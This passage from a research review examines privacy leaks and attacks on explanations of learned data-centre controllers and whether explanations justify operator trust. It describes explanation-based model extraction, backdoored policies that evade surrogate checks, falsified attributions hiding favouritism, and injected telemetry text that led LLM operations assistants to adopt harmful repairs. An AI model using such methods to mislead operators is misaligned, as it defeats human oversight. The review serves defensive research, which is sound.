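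The counterfactuals weren't always close to the boundary either. One published example, for a woman with no capital gains, proposed a doctorate and $33,703 in gains. A smaller change might well have been enough. Such an answer shows an attacker less precisely where the boundary is, but it still helps to train a copy.

A more recent review, *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), covers 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, 13 of which concern extraction. None of the targets is a scheduler or any other policy trained by reinforcement learning. The review separates what an attacker knows about a model from how the attacker gets explanations, because the usual labels mix the two. A service described as "black-box" can keep every parameter secret and still return gradients. With gradients, Milli and colleagues needed 10 queries to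 train a copy of a handwritten-digit classifier to 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 when queries returned only labels.

Turning explanations off doesn't necessarily end the attack. An attacker can train a substitute model on the service's predictions, generate explanations from the substitute, and use those instead. Oksuz and colleagues report that explanations made this way kept part of the advantage of the service's own explanations in one extraction study. Such explanations also helped reconstruct private images from a model that offered no explanations.

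Few studies isolate how much explanations help in copying a model. Yan and colleagues did so by comparing copies trained on predictions alone with copies trained on predictions and feature attributions. Adding the attributions raised the copies' accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points or less on two simple image datasets and by 7 to 9 points on two harder ones.

The most careful comparison is in *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested the components of an attack that uses LIME and SHAP attributions to decide which features to change in its next query. Across six datasets and five kinds of classifier, choosing features at random worked as well as following the attributions. The attack did benefit from another part of LIME's output. To explain a numerical feature, LIME sorts its values into bins and reports the edges of the bin. Using these edges as the next values to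 try raised fidelity by 6.7 points on average and by as much as 41 points.

By default, however, the edges are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the explanation tool's reference data, so they reveal nothing about the model. Edges that the attacker calculated from a separate sample worked about as well as the service's. The service's edges did help when the attacker's sample was badly unrepresentative. With examples from only 6 of 17 classes in one dataset and 4 of 10 in another, they gave the attacker 5.4 points more than the attacker's own edges did.

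The second situation may be the realistic one for a scheduler, because a tenant who only submits small jobs knows little about the rest of the cluster's work. But this is an inference from classifiers that return probabilities to an attacker who knows the model type. Tenants usually don't see probabilities or know the model type.

### Copying policies trained by reinforcement learning

Researchers have copied reinforcement-learning policies without using explanations, usually through imitation learning, in which a new policy learns to reproduce recorded decisions. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, showed that an attacker can copy a policy this way and then use the copy to attack the original. Wu and colleagues describe experiments in which input changes designed using a copy also fooled the original, more often when the copy had learned from more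 recorded decisions. They add that research on copying such policies remains limited.

*Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2020) describes the most detailed attack. The attacker can run the victim in its normal environment and watch its states and actions, but doesn't know how the developer trained it, so the attacker first identifies the training algorithm. To make this possible, the team trained 50 agents with each of five common algorithms, then trained a classifier to recognise the algorithm from a sequence of actions. On the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the classifier was right 82% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

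The attacker then trains two networks against each other, one to imitate the victim and the other to distinguish the imitation from the original. The team reports that copies earned the same reward as the victim and reached up to 97% fidelity. They measured fidelity by comparing action probabilities, so the figure can't be compared with the agreement rate of a decision tree. In one test, an attacker who guessed the wrong algorithm for the victim never matched its reward.

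Copying a policy is close to what Metis does when it fits a tree to a policy's recorded decisions. But the developer has permission and can run the policy in any state. A tenant usually can't see the state, much of which describes other people's jobs, and so has decisions without most of the inputs that led to them. Imitation learning needs both. An explanation could therefore help a tenant copy a scheduler by supplying missing inputs, a benefit that matters little in the classifier studies. For example, the job comparisons by Zhang and colleagues give the running times and task counts of two competing jobs along with the scheduler's choice, so enough of them would make a training set. Nobody appears to have tried this.

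*Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers* (Sajid, Shen and Shoukry, 2023) describes a different attack, on controllers of physical systems, in which the attacker knows approximately what the reward is and how the system behaves. Training stops when small adjustments to the policy no longer improve the reward, so the attacker looks for all the policies where that would happen, then narrows them down by observing the real controller. In principle, an explanation that splits up the reward, such as CrystalBox's, would supply some of the knowledge this attack needs.

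The attack's first step samples policies from a grid over every adjustable number in the network. Even with only two values for each of Decima's 12,736 numbers, the grid would have $2^{12{,}736}$ points. The attack is plausible for very small controllers but infeasible in this form for the learned schedulers in the literature.

### Learning about past jobs

In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a record tries to find out whether it was in a model's training data. For a scheduler, the record might describe a large and unusual job, and a positive answer would suggest that a particular company had used the cluster. The attack works when a model behaves differently on its training data, and explanations can make that difference easier to detect. Oksuz and colleagues describe some attacks that measure how much the scores in an attribution vary. Others measure the distance from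 a record to its counterfactual, because the decision boundary is often farther from records the model was trained on.

The results vary widely. In one test on credit records, an attack based on counterfactual distance identified 5.13% of training records while wrongly flagging 1% of other records. On several other combinations of data and counterfactual method, it did little better than guessing. In a test on brain recordings, adding counterfactuals raised an attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%. A stronger attack on images measured how the model's confidence fell when the attacker altered the pixels that an attribution marked as important. But a version that chose image regions without any explanation also did much better than older attacks, so the attributions account for only part of the improvement.

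Published surrogates can also reveal information about their training records. One study in the review found that a readable surrogate could reveal more about its training records than the model it imitated.

All these results come from classifiers. DeepRM learned from simulated jobs, so explanations of it can't reveal real tenants' records. Explanations of a controller trained on a company's production traces could reveal them, and unusual jobs would probably be the most exposed, because unusual records tend to leak most in the classifier studies.

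LIME's bin edges could also leak information about the traces without revealing any single job. If an operator used LIME with its default settings to explain a scheduler, and the top bin for job size began at 16 cores, readers would learn that about a quarter of the jobs in the reference data requested more than 16 cores. Magara and colleagues treat the edges as harmless to the model's secrecy because they come from the data, but for the same reason the edges could undermine a company's efforts to hide how large its customers' jobs are.

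### Learning what other tenants are doing now

Suppose a tenant asks why a job hasn't started and is told, "Your job is waiting because another user holds 48 of the 64 accelerators" (specialised chips used to train AI models). The message is accurate and useful, but a competitor can learn from it that someone is running a very large job. A tenant who asks every hour can also find out when that job began and ended. On a cluster with only a few customers, the tenant may be able to guess whose job it is.

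*Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) distinguishes deliberate attacks on explanations from explanations that expose confidential information by accident. The waiting message is the second kind, so no attack is necessary. Copying the policy wouldn't reveal the same information, because a copy shows how the scheduler would respond to a given load but not what the load is.

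A tenant could learn some of this without the message. If jobs start as soon as they fit, the tenant can submit one that needs 32 accelerators, see whether it starts, and keep halving the remaining range. This reveals the number of free accelerators in at most seven tests, provided the load doesn't change during them. The tests are less reliable with a scheduler like DeepRM, which sometimes holds back jobs that would fit. The tests also can't show whether one user or twenty hold the other accelerators. Much of what the message adds therefore comes from the words "another user", and a message that gave only the number of free accelerators would add much less.

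A feature attribution can reveal the same number less obviously. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs. For a linear model whose inputs are independent, the share of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=w_i(x_i-\bar{x}_i)$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the input's average value. Suppose a system predicts half a minute of extra waiting for each accelerator that others hold, and they hold 20 on average. If the explanation attributes 14 minutes of a tenant's wait to this input, the tenant can calculate that others now hold $14/0.5+20=48$ accelerators. A tenant who doesn't know the weight and the average can work them out from two earlier explanations, received when the load was different and the tenant knew what it was.

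Attacks of this type have worked outside infrastructure. Oksuz and colleagues describe a study by Luo and colleagues in which an attacker used their own queries to learn how inputs relate to SHAP scores, then reconstructed another customer's private inputs from that customer's explanation. The attack worked on machine-learning services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. Another study proved that the reconstruction is exact for linear regression with exact SHAP scores. In both studies, the attacker needed someone else's explanation. A tenant of a shared cluster might be able to learn about other tenants from its own explanation, because their load is one of the inputs behind it.

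*Privacy Implications of Explainable AI in Data-Driven Systems* (Ezzeddine, 2024) summarises one test that does involve infrastructure. It concerns network function virtualisation, which runs firewalls and similar equipment as software on ordinary servers. Several parties trained a model together, each contributing different measurements without sharing them. An attacker on the server side used gradient-based attributions to carry out additional tasks without access to the original measurements. Such an attacker takes part in running the model and has far more access than a tenant, so the result is better evidence of what an untrustworthy partner could learn than of what a waiting message would reveal.

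## Do explanations give operators good reason to trust a learned controller?

The main argument for accepting the disclosures described so far is that explanations help operators trust a controller. But operators can also feel confident in an unreliable controller. Their trust is warranted when they rely on the controller where it is right and overrule it where it is wrong. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measures this by whether participants change an initial choice after seeing an AI system's suggestion. Switching to a correct suggestion counts as warranted trust, switching to a wrong one as overtrust, and keeping a wrong first choice despite a correct suggestion as undertrust.

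People's stated trust is distinct from their behaviour, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measures both. It notes that people may also rely too much on a system to avoid responsibility for a decision. An operator who has to justify an outage might point to the controller's reasonable-looking explanation, whether or not they believed it.

Operators can base their trust in a learned controller on its performance against a good alternative, a trial on a small part of the system, their ability to overrule it, and their understanding of how it decides. Explanations contribute mainly to that understanding.

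### Performance against a fair baseline

A controller that does worse than a simple rule isn't worth running, however well its operator understands it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, compared six common reinforcement-learning algorithms with a threshold rule modelled on the Kubernetes autoscaler. Each controlled the number of copies of a simulated web service, between 1 and 10, and made a decision every 15 seconds for an hour. The rule sets the new number of copies to

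$$n_{\text{new}}=\left\lceil n\cdot\frac{\text{CPU}}{70}\right\rceil$$

where $n$ is the current number and CPU is the processor load in percent. The brackets mean rounding up, so four copies at 90% load become six.

The team trained each algorithm five times on traffic that varied randomly between 30 and 250 requests a minute. It then tested the trained versions on that traffic and, without retraining, on five other patterns. The table gives the average number of missed service targets for the threshold rule and the four algorithms that worked reliably, with their extra cost relative to the rule in brackets. A target was missed when response times or errors exceeded a set limit.

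| Controller | Wandering traffic | Random bursts | One sudden spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule | 10.8 | 30.0 | 15.0 |
| PPO | 12.6 (+13%) | 13.7 (+24%) | 19.1 (+43%) |
| SAC | 1.9 (+28%) | 8.1 (+48%) | 18.9 (+86%) |
| A2C | 12.9 (+31%) | 12.4 (+52%) | 23.3 (+71%) |
| DQN | 31.2 (+13%) | 17.4 (+16%) | 32.5 (+48%) |

On the other three patterns (constant, periodic and steadily rising traffic), the rule missed no targets and was again the cheapest of the five. Learning helped most with random bursts, where PPO cut the misses by 54%. For an operator with such traffic, PPO is worth its extra cost if avoiding one miss is worth more than about 1.5% of the rule's hourly bill. The paper's abstract claims an advantage for the best learned controllers on sudden spikes too, but in its results the rule missed the fewest targets there.

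These results are a reason not to assume that a learned controller is better, but they are not conclusive. Training was short, at 50,000 steps, and results varied a lot between training runs. The rule's 70% target is a common production setting that the team did not tune for each pattern, so a tuned rule might have done even better. The miss counts also need explaining. The paper defines a miss as a decision step on which the service missed its target, and a test has only 240 steps, yet one of the two failed algorithms averages 989 misses.

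Khilji and colleagues re-evaluated three learned systems and found that a learned autoscaler's lead also shrank against a stronger baseline. An operator would not learn from any explanation of PPO's decisions that a one-line formula does the same job more cheaply, so the operator has to run the formula and compare the results.

### Trial runs and overrides

Simulations leave things out, so a cautious operator tests a new controller in stages. At first the new controller only recommends actions, and the old one still manages the machines. Then it manages a few machines, and later more if nothing goes wrong.

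The longer such a trial runs without a serious error, the lower the error rate it can rule out. If each decision independently has a probability $p$ of being a serious error, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ decisions is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. A trial of 3,000 decisions without a serious error therefore rules out error rates above 0.1% with 95% confidence. At one decision every 15 seconds, the trial takes 12.5 hours.

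Real decisions aren't independent, however, and how a controller behaves on a quiet night is little guide to how it will behave in the minute when concert tickets go on sale. Understanding the controller could make a trial better evidence, because an operator who knows that it reacts strongly to rising latency can make sure the trial includes periods when latency rises.

Nobody can review 240 decisions an hour, so operators mostly overrule a controller by setting fixed limits and keeping the old rule ready. Such limits can be very effective. In all five training runs, DDPG, one of the failed algorithms in the benchmark, learned to keep a single copy running whatever the traffic. This policy was the cheapest in the study and missed by far the most targets. A minimum of three copies would probably have prevented most of the harm, without the operator needing to know anything about the neural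 network. Limits are less useful against mistakes within the allowed range, such as constant switching between four copies and eight.

### What understanding adds

Performance tests can show that a controller fails without showing what to change. This is Patel and colleagues' main argument for Agua, the tool that explains decisions through named concepts. They argue that operators struggle to adopt learned controllers because the controllers are hard to interpret and debug. Concepts such as "volatile network conditions" let engineers apply what they already know.

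The team's debugging example is Aurora, the congestion controller that slowed down as if latency were rising when it wasn't. The team concluded that Aurora had too little information about latency. They extended its history from 10 measurements to 15, added average latency to its inputs, lowered the learning rate and encouraged more exploration during training. The retrained Aurora stayed close to the link's full capacity.

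The explanation evidently led the engineers to a repair that worked. But they changed the inputs and the training settings together, so the result doesn't show that their diagnosis was right. Retraining Aurora with the new settings and the old inputs would have tested the diagnosis.

In the second example, conditions changed after training. Gelato, the controller for live television, was trained on network recordings from April and May 2021. By June 2024, connection speeds on the same streaming service had changed considerably, but a plot of the speeds didn't show how. Patel and colleagues used Agua to label each recording with its three most important concepts. Volatile speeds and rapidly depleting buffers had become more common, while stable buffers and extreme network degradation had become rarer.

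They then retrained Gelato only on recordings of the kinds that had become more common. Viewing quality improved steadily and ended up higher than with retraining on all the new recordings, even when that retraining ran for more than 10 million steps. They didn't compare this with a selection made without Agua, such as the recordings in which speed varied most. Patel and colleagues cite earlier findings that reinforcement learning is difficult when training conditions vary widely, so any sensible way of narrowing the conditions might have helped.

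A cluster operator could use the same approach to learn that long jobs have become more common since the scheduler was trained. That would be a good reason to trust the scheduler less until someone retrains it, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

In both examples, the researchers acted as the operator. Patel had also helped to build Gelato, so they knew much more about it than an engineer would know about a controller from a supplier. Researchers could test whether Agua helps such engineers by planting faults in a controller and comparing how often people find the cause with and without Agua. The published use cases include no such test.

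### Do the concepts match the controller's reasoning?

An explanation can mislead an operator even if nobody has falsified it. Agua's high agreement with the controllers' actions doesn't rule this out. Patel and colleagues also tested whether Agua's concept labels are stable by having a language model describe the same situation repeatedly and checking how often the five most prominent concepts stayed the same. The overlap was over 80% for each system. This is weaker evidence of stability for Aurora, which has only eight concepts, because two random selections of five would overlap by 62.5% on average.

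Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst (2026), in *Measuring Concept Completeness for Explainability in AI-Driven Network Functions*, asked how much of a model's internal activity Agua's concepts cover. A neural network represents each input as a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with many dimensions. Each concept corresponds to a direction in that space. The team calculated how much of the variation between points lies along the concept directions and their combinations:

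$$\kappa=\frac{\sum_i\lVert \hat z_i-\mu_{\hat z}\rVert^2}{\sum_i\lVert z_i-\mu_z\rVert^2}$$

Here $z_i$ is the representation of input $i$, $\hat z_i$ is the part of it that the concept directions can reproduce, and $\mu_z$ and $\mu_{\hat z}$ are their averages. If a representation has two dimensions with variances of 9 and 1, a single concept that points along the first dimension covers 90% of the variation.

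Agua's concepts covered 13.3% of the variation for video streaming, 12.7% for the attack detector and 8.7% for congestion control. These low scores don't necessarily mean that the concepts explain the controllers' actions poorly, because much of a network's internal variation may have no effect on its actions. The paper attributes the scores to the size of the space, which, oddly for three unrelated systems, has 3,096 dimensions in each case. Since the paper also deals with language-model representations, the scores may describe the text representations used to train Agua rather than the controllers' own networks.

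Because the space is large, Niedermayer and colleagues kept only the components with the most variation and measured how many of them the concepts could cover almost completely. The congestion-control concepts covered components that account for about 76% of the variation, which the team calls substantial completeness. The figures for the other two systems were about 58% and 63%, which the team calls moderate.

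This second measure has a serious weakness, because almost any eight directions can be combined to reach every point in a space of eight components, whatever the directions mean, just as any two arrows that aren't parallel can be combined to reach every point on a sheet of paper. Eight meaningless concepts would therefore cover the eight strongest components as completely as Agua's eight. The 76% may mainly show that a few components account for most of the variation. The team didn't report a comparison with random directions for the three systems, and it acknowledges that variance can miss features that vary little but decide the outcome.

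Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested random concepts, though with models that classify images. They started from a perfect explanation, made from the model's own last layer, and then replaced its parts with random values. A sound measure of faithfulness should give lower scores as the explanation becomes more random, but one existing measure gave the perfect explanation 9% agreement with the model and the fully random one 97.6%. That measure trains an additional neural network to derive the answer from the concepts, so a high score can reflect what the network has learned rather than how faithful the explanation is.

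Kumar and Ahuja proposed a simpler measure, which adds up the concepts, weighted by the importance the explanation gives them, and compares the result with all of the model's outputs. They used it to test seven methods that discover concepts automatically and judged none faithful. In the main test, the best method matched the model's top answer 99.2% of the time, but matching the model completely would have required moving 19.5% of the method's predicted probability between classes.

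More worryingly, when Kumar and Ahuja kept the right concepts but assigned their importance at random, the explanation still matched the model's top answer 97.5% of the time. An operator uses these importance values to find out why the controller acted, but the agreement rate in this test gave almost no sign that they were meaningless.

Agua's agreement rate also counts only matching actions, but Agua may be less exposed to the problem. It predicts the action using the same weights it displays, so random weights would presumably lower its agreement. It is still unclear whether a score labelled "rapidly increasing latency" measures that. A good test would be to replace Agua's concepts with unrelated phrases and check how far the agreement falls.

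### Rejecting wrong decisions

Even an accurate explanation is useful only if people act on it sensibly. Suppose an operator reviews 1,000 decisions, 40 of which are wrong. Explanations raise the operator's acceptance rate from 80% to 95%, for right and wrong decisions alike.

| | Without explanations | With explanations | With explanations that help people spot errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions accepted, out of 960 | 768 | 912 | 912 |
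| Wrong decisions accepted, out of 40 | 32 | 38 | 20 |
| Share of accepted decisions that are wrong | 4.0% | 4.0% | 2.1% |

In the second column, the operator trusts the controller more but is no better at recognising its mistakes. The operator accepts 144 more correct decisions and 6 more wrong ones, so the explanations help only if a wrong decision does less than 24 times as much harm as a correct one does good. It is quite possible for the harm to be greater than that in a data centre, where a good decision may save a few seconds of computing time and a bad one may take an online shop offline on its busiest day.

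Experiments suggest that explanations often work as in the second column. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with the help of an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Half also received written explanations. People followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They overruled wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

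If these rates applied to the 1,000 decisions, operators would accept about 45 more correct decisions and one more wrong one. Explanations improved people's overall accuracy in the experiment because most of the advice was right and people followed more of it. They did not make people better at noticing when the advice was wrong.

The experiment also showed some participants what the system concluded from each of its two sources, photographs and technical specifications. When the two conclusions agreed, people followed the advice more, although it was no more likely to be right. When the conclusions conflicted, seeing the conflict didn't change people's decisions. An operator could likewise trust two explanation tools too much because they agree. If both tools learned from the same records of the controller's behaviour, their agreement is weak evidence that either is correct.

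Earlier studies had similar results. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but predictions with explanations helped no more than predictions alone. Another analysis, of 106 experiments, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. However, one study that Mishra and colleagues cite found that when explanations contained inconsistencies, people relied less on wrong answers in particular.

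Whether an explanation misleads people also depends on their experience and on how it is presented. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, people without AI experience who saw a text explanation switched to the AI's suggestion in 73.3% of the cases where it was wrong. People with AI experience did so in 36.9% of such cases when they saw text, but in 59.0% when they saw bar charts. Agua also presents its explanations as bar charts, but the comparison is only suggestive, because the study's participants faced an unfamiliar task, while operators work with their networks every day.

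None of these participants was operating computing infrastructure, and professional operators may well do better. A car buyer judges one piece of advice at a time, whereas an operator mostly decides whether to leave a controller running and investigates individual decisions only when something looks wrong. For operators, over-reliance is therefore dangerous mainly because they may stop checking the controller, and less because they may approve a bad decision.

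Mishra and colleagues also cite research in which people's reliance depended more on whether they could check a claim for themselves than on whether they got an explanation. This may be the best argument for explaining controllers, because operators can check the explanations against telemetry. Agua's explanation of Aurora was useful because it conflicted with the measurements. An operator who had read only the explanation might have concluded that Aurora was right to slow down.

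Interfaces can encourage such checks. One approach, cognitive forcing, makes people do more before they accept advice, for example by requiring them to commit to their own answer first. Mishra and colleagues report that it reduces over-reliance but takes more effort. Operators can make that effort for a major change to a cluster but not for a decision that comes up every 15 seconds.

### Policies that operators can read directly

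If operators can read the policy itself, they don't have to wonder whether a separate explanation matches it. The cluster scheduler by Asenov and colleagues comes close, because reinforcement learning only sets the weights of eight existing scoring rules, and operators can check a decision by adding up the weighted scores. Suppose one machine scores 0.9 for tight packing and 0.2 for having the necessary files, and another scores 0.4 and 0.8. With equal weights, the second machine wins by 1.2 to 1.1. If the weight on packing doubles, the first wins by 2.0 to 1.6.

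The design also limits what can go wrong. The scheduler still removes unsuitable machines before it scores the rest, so no choice of weights can send a job to a machine without enough memory. An operator who dislikes the new weights can restore the old ones.

In simulations of conditions like those in training, the learned weights improved a combined performance score by 33% over fixed weights and by 20% over the best of three conventional tuning methods. On new types of cluster and workload, these gains fell to 20% and 6%. Each method could try five sets of weights, including the default set, and keep the best. On a live cluster, an operator without a good simulator would have to test the other four sets on real jobs.

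The weights are easy to read but not always easy to interpret. Two of the eight rules can both favour nearly full machines, and a third favours nearly empty ones, so one weight alone can mislead. The weights also change with the conditions. The rule based on machine type received little weight in the familiar tests but a fairly high one in one of the new tests, where an operator who had learned to ignore it would have been misled. A neural network chooses the weights, so the operator can see which weights it chose but not why.

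The heuristic that AlphaEvolve found for Google's clusters is readable in a stronger sense, because the finished rule is ordinary code that doesn't use a neural network. AlphaEvolve uses language models to improve an algorithm by changing its code directly (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The language models may be impossible to understand, but an engineer doesn't need to understand them to review the resulting code.

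According to VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, the heuristic addresses stranded resources. For example, a machine with twenty free processor cores but no free memory can't accept another job, so those cores go unused. VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaEvolve* reports that Google tested the heuristic in a simulator. Google DeepMind lists predictability and ease of deployment among the benefits of readable code.

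Predictability matters most in rare conditions, which trial runs test poorly. Engineers can work out from the code what the heuristic would do on a machine with no free memory, even if testing never covered that situation. They can't do this reliably with a surrogate, because it may differ from the real policy in situations that its training records don't cover. Google's evidence that the heuristic works well comes from the simulator and more than a year of use in production, not from the readability of the code. An operator would want the same kind of evidence for a neural network.

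## Can an attacker falsify the explanation an operator sees?

Explanations can mislead operators without anyone intending it. For example, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that saliency maps of game-playing agents were useful for exploring the agents' behaviour but not for explaining it. An attacker can also falsify an explanation so that an operator keeps running a sabotaged controller or switches off a healthy one.

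A post-hoc explanation is the output $g(f,x)$ of a program $g$ that takes a model $f$ and an input $x$. An attacker can tamper with the program, the model or the input. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) surveys more than 50 papers and uses this notation to sort the ten most common attacks.

| Point of entry | Access needed | Who might have it in a data centre |
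|---|---|---|
| Inputs, $x$ | The ability to submit work or traffic, or write access to the telemetry for full control | Tenants and outsiders, for the part their own activity affects; an intruder in the monitoring system |
| Model, $f$ | Control of training, or permission to replace the finished model | The controller's supplier; an insider who installs updates |
| Explanation program, $g$ | Write access to the program, its settings or its reference data | The supplier of the explanation tool; an insider who maintains the dashboards |

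Tenants have the easiest access but usually little control, because most of what a scheduler observes concerns other people's work. A very active tenant has more control. In a hypothetical scenario about an assistant that recommends software, *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) warns that a single tenant could account for 90% of the failures recorded for a tool and so distort statistics that affect everyone. An autoscaler that relies on average response times could have the same problem.

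A supplier may provide both the controller and the tool that explains it. An operator who uses that tool to check the controller then has no independent evidence about either.

An insider may be able to falsify an explanation just by changing the reference data, without understanding machine learning. In the earlier example, SHAP attributed 14 minutes of a tenant's wait to other tenants' load, because they held 48 accelerators compared with an average of 20 in the reference data. If the insider replaces that data with records from a week when the average was 48, the attribution falls to zero. The prediction stays the same, but the explanation no longer shows that the cluster is crowded.

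### Changing the decision, the explanation or both

*Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2022) distinguishes attacks by what they change. Suppose a scheduler should hold back a long job because the cluster is busy, and an accurate attribution would put most of the weight on the job's length.

An attacker who wants the job to start early can change the decision and keep the original explanation, so that the operator sees the usual weights. An attacker who wants the operator to distrust the scheduler can leave the decision alone and move most of the weight in the explanation to the customer's name, so that a properly working scheduler appears to show favouritism. The attacker can also change both, making the job start early and supplying a plausible reason, such as that the free machine already held the job's files.

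How useful each attack is depends on the kind of explanation. Noppel and colleagues point out that keeping the original explanation makes sense for images but is pointless for malware detection. An analyst would notice if the system called a program harmless and then listed its malicious features. The same applies to schedulers. An attribution that only marks length as important fits both a job that waited and a job that started. The explanation "held back because of its length" doesn't fit a job that is already running, so the attacker would have to change both the decision and the explanation.

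An operator's mistaken beliefs can also help the attacker. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) describes an attack that gets the model to confirm a mistake a person has already made. An operator who wrongly blames a slow service on heavy traffic might stop looking if the explanation blames traffic too. There is little evidence on how often this would deceive people. Nadeem and colleagues found that only 14% of cases in security research included a user study to evaluate the explanations.

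### Falsified attributions

The first attacks on attributions changed the input. In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues made slight changes to images that drastically changed the attribution but left the classifier's answer the same. Dombrowski and colleagues went further and made the attribution match a target of their choice.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) restates Dombrowski's explanation of why this works. When an input crosses from one linear piece of a network to the next, the gradient can jump even though the output hardly changes. In the earlier example, $f(x)=3\max(x_1,0)+2\max(x_2,0)$ with $x_1=1$, moving $x_2$ from 0.01 to −0.01 lowers the output only from 3.02 to 3.00, but the gradient for $x_2$ falls from 2 to 0. An operator who read the gradient as importance would conclude that $x_2$ had stopped mattering. The paper adds that the change in the attribution can be arbitrarily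 large. That can't be true of the gradient of a fixed network, which has finitely many pieces and therefore finitely many gradients.

Tenants would probably find such attacks harder than these researchers did. An attacker can adjust many thousands of pixels in an image by tiny amounts, but a tenant controls only a few numbers about their own jobs, and some of these, such as the number of cores, must be integers. Many of the attacks also require the model's gradients, although Baniecki and Biecek mention later methods that work without access to the model.

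LIME and the common version of SHAP don't use gradients, but they are vulnerable in another way because they test the model on artificial inputs, many of which look unlike any real case. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model can discriminate in real cases and behave differently on the artificial ones. In real cases, their models based decisions on a single sensitive feature, which was race in two datasets and gender in a third. They designed the attack to make the explanations name irrelevant features instead. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) uses the same datasets and set-up to test a newer explanation method. In principle, a supplier could hide a scheduler's preference for certain customers in the same way.

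In a more recent test, *The Unseen Hand* (2026) attacked a classifier that works with diabetes records. After the attack, the SHAP score of the protected feature was effectively zero, and standard measures of fairness were close to ideal. The published scores cover one dataset and one simple type of model. Even so, an auditor who sees a score of zero for the customer's name cannot conclude that a scheduler treats customers equally.

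### Planted behaviour and false surrogates

Noppel and colleagues tampered with the model instead of the input. They retrained image classifiers to behave normally unless an input contained a particular mark, which triggered a decision, an explanation or both chosen by the attacker. The attack worked against explanations produced using gradients, class activation maps (the family that includes Grad-CAM) and relevance propagation. One model could respond to several marks, each with its own false explanation. The attack could also defeat a defence that uses explanations to look for planted behaviour.

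They then altered a classifier that detects malicious Android apps so that it labelled marked malware as harmless and the explanation highlighted the app's harmless features. The attacker in these tests controls the training process. In a data centre, that attacker would most likely be the supplier, although Noppel and colleagues note that an intruder could achieve the same by replacing the whole model.

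A surrogate can be false even if nobody has tampered with the policy. Vadillo and colleagues describe earlier work that produced surrogates that closely matched a biased model but used acceptable features in place of the sensitive ones, which is possible when the features are correlated. Suppose a scheduler secretly puts one customer's jobs first, and that customer submitted 100 of 1,000 recorded jobs. A particular software library is needed by 95 of the customer's jobs and 10 of the other 900. A surrogate with the rule "jobs that need this library go first" agrees with the scheduler on 985 jobs, a fidelity of 98.5%. The operator would see a technical reason for what is really favouritism, and the high fidelity would make it more convincing.

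A supplier can also plant behaviour that will not appear in an accurately fitted surrogate. *BACKDOORL* (2021) planted behaviour in agents trained by reinforcement learning to play competitive games. Such an agent plays to win until its opponent performs a certain series of actions, then tries to lose as quickly as possible. The paper assumes that the developer plants this behaviour and that the user can't find it in the network's parameters. For a scheduler, the trigger might be an unusual sequence of job sizes. If that sequence never occurs in the records used to fit a decision tree, the tree can match every recorded decision and still omit the planted behaviour.

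Operators may also be slow to notice the failure once the trigger occurs. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) found that such an agent fails over several steps, and that the failure is hard to recognise at the first step. Checking the total reward after about 40 steps was a safer test. That would take ten minutes for an autoscaler that makes a decision every 15 seconds, though the 40-step figure comes from games and might be quite different for infrastructure.

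Neither paper tested a falsified explanation. Two brief searches found no such test on any controller trained by reinforcement learning, and the attacks Cheng and colleagues describe use accurate explanations to find an agent's weaknesses. The evidence on false attributions therefore comes from classifiers, mainly of images and of records about people. Learned controllers use similar neural networks, so attacks that falsify a classifier's explanations may well work on them too. But a controller makes a long series of connected decisions, and an attacker might find it harder to keep its explanations plausible for hours than to falsify a single one.

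### Assistants that read logs and explain them in prose

The evidence is more direct for operations assistants built on large language models. These systems read logs and other telemetry, write a diagnosis and propose or carry out a repair. An operator might well ask one why a cluster has slowed down, although it is not a learned controller in the sense used so far. An attacker can mislead the assistant without tampering with the model, because applications often log part of a failed request, which the attacker can write and the assistant then reads.

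*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested such attacks on three demonstration applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking site. The attacker had no special access or inside knowledge. The attacker sent requests that caused errors and placed text in the telemetry. This text gave a false cause for the errors and recommended a harmful repair: installing software from an untrusted source, returning to a version with known security holes, or weakening a security setting.

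The team tested two assistant designs with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Across 180 trials, the assistant adopted the attacker's repair 90% of the time. The most resistant combination of design and model did so in 82.2% of its trials. The hotel site was the hardest target, where the attack succeeded 82% of the time (the paper's separate count of 13 failures in 60 runs would make it 78%). The attacker's text could reach that site's telemetry only through web addresses, and URL encoding garbled it.

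The team also tried ten standard prompt injections, a cruder attack that uses text written to override a model's instructions. None succeeded, and the assistant recognised about half of the attempts as malicious. The false diagnosis evidently worked better because it seemed to help the assistant with its task.

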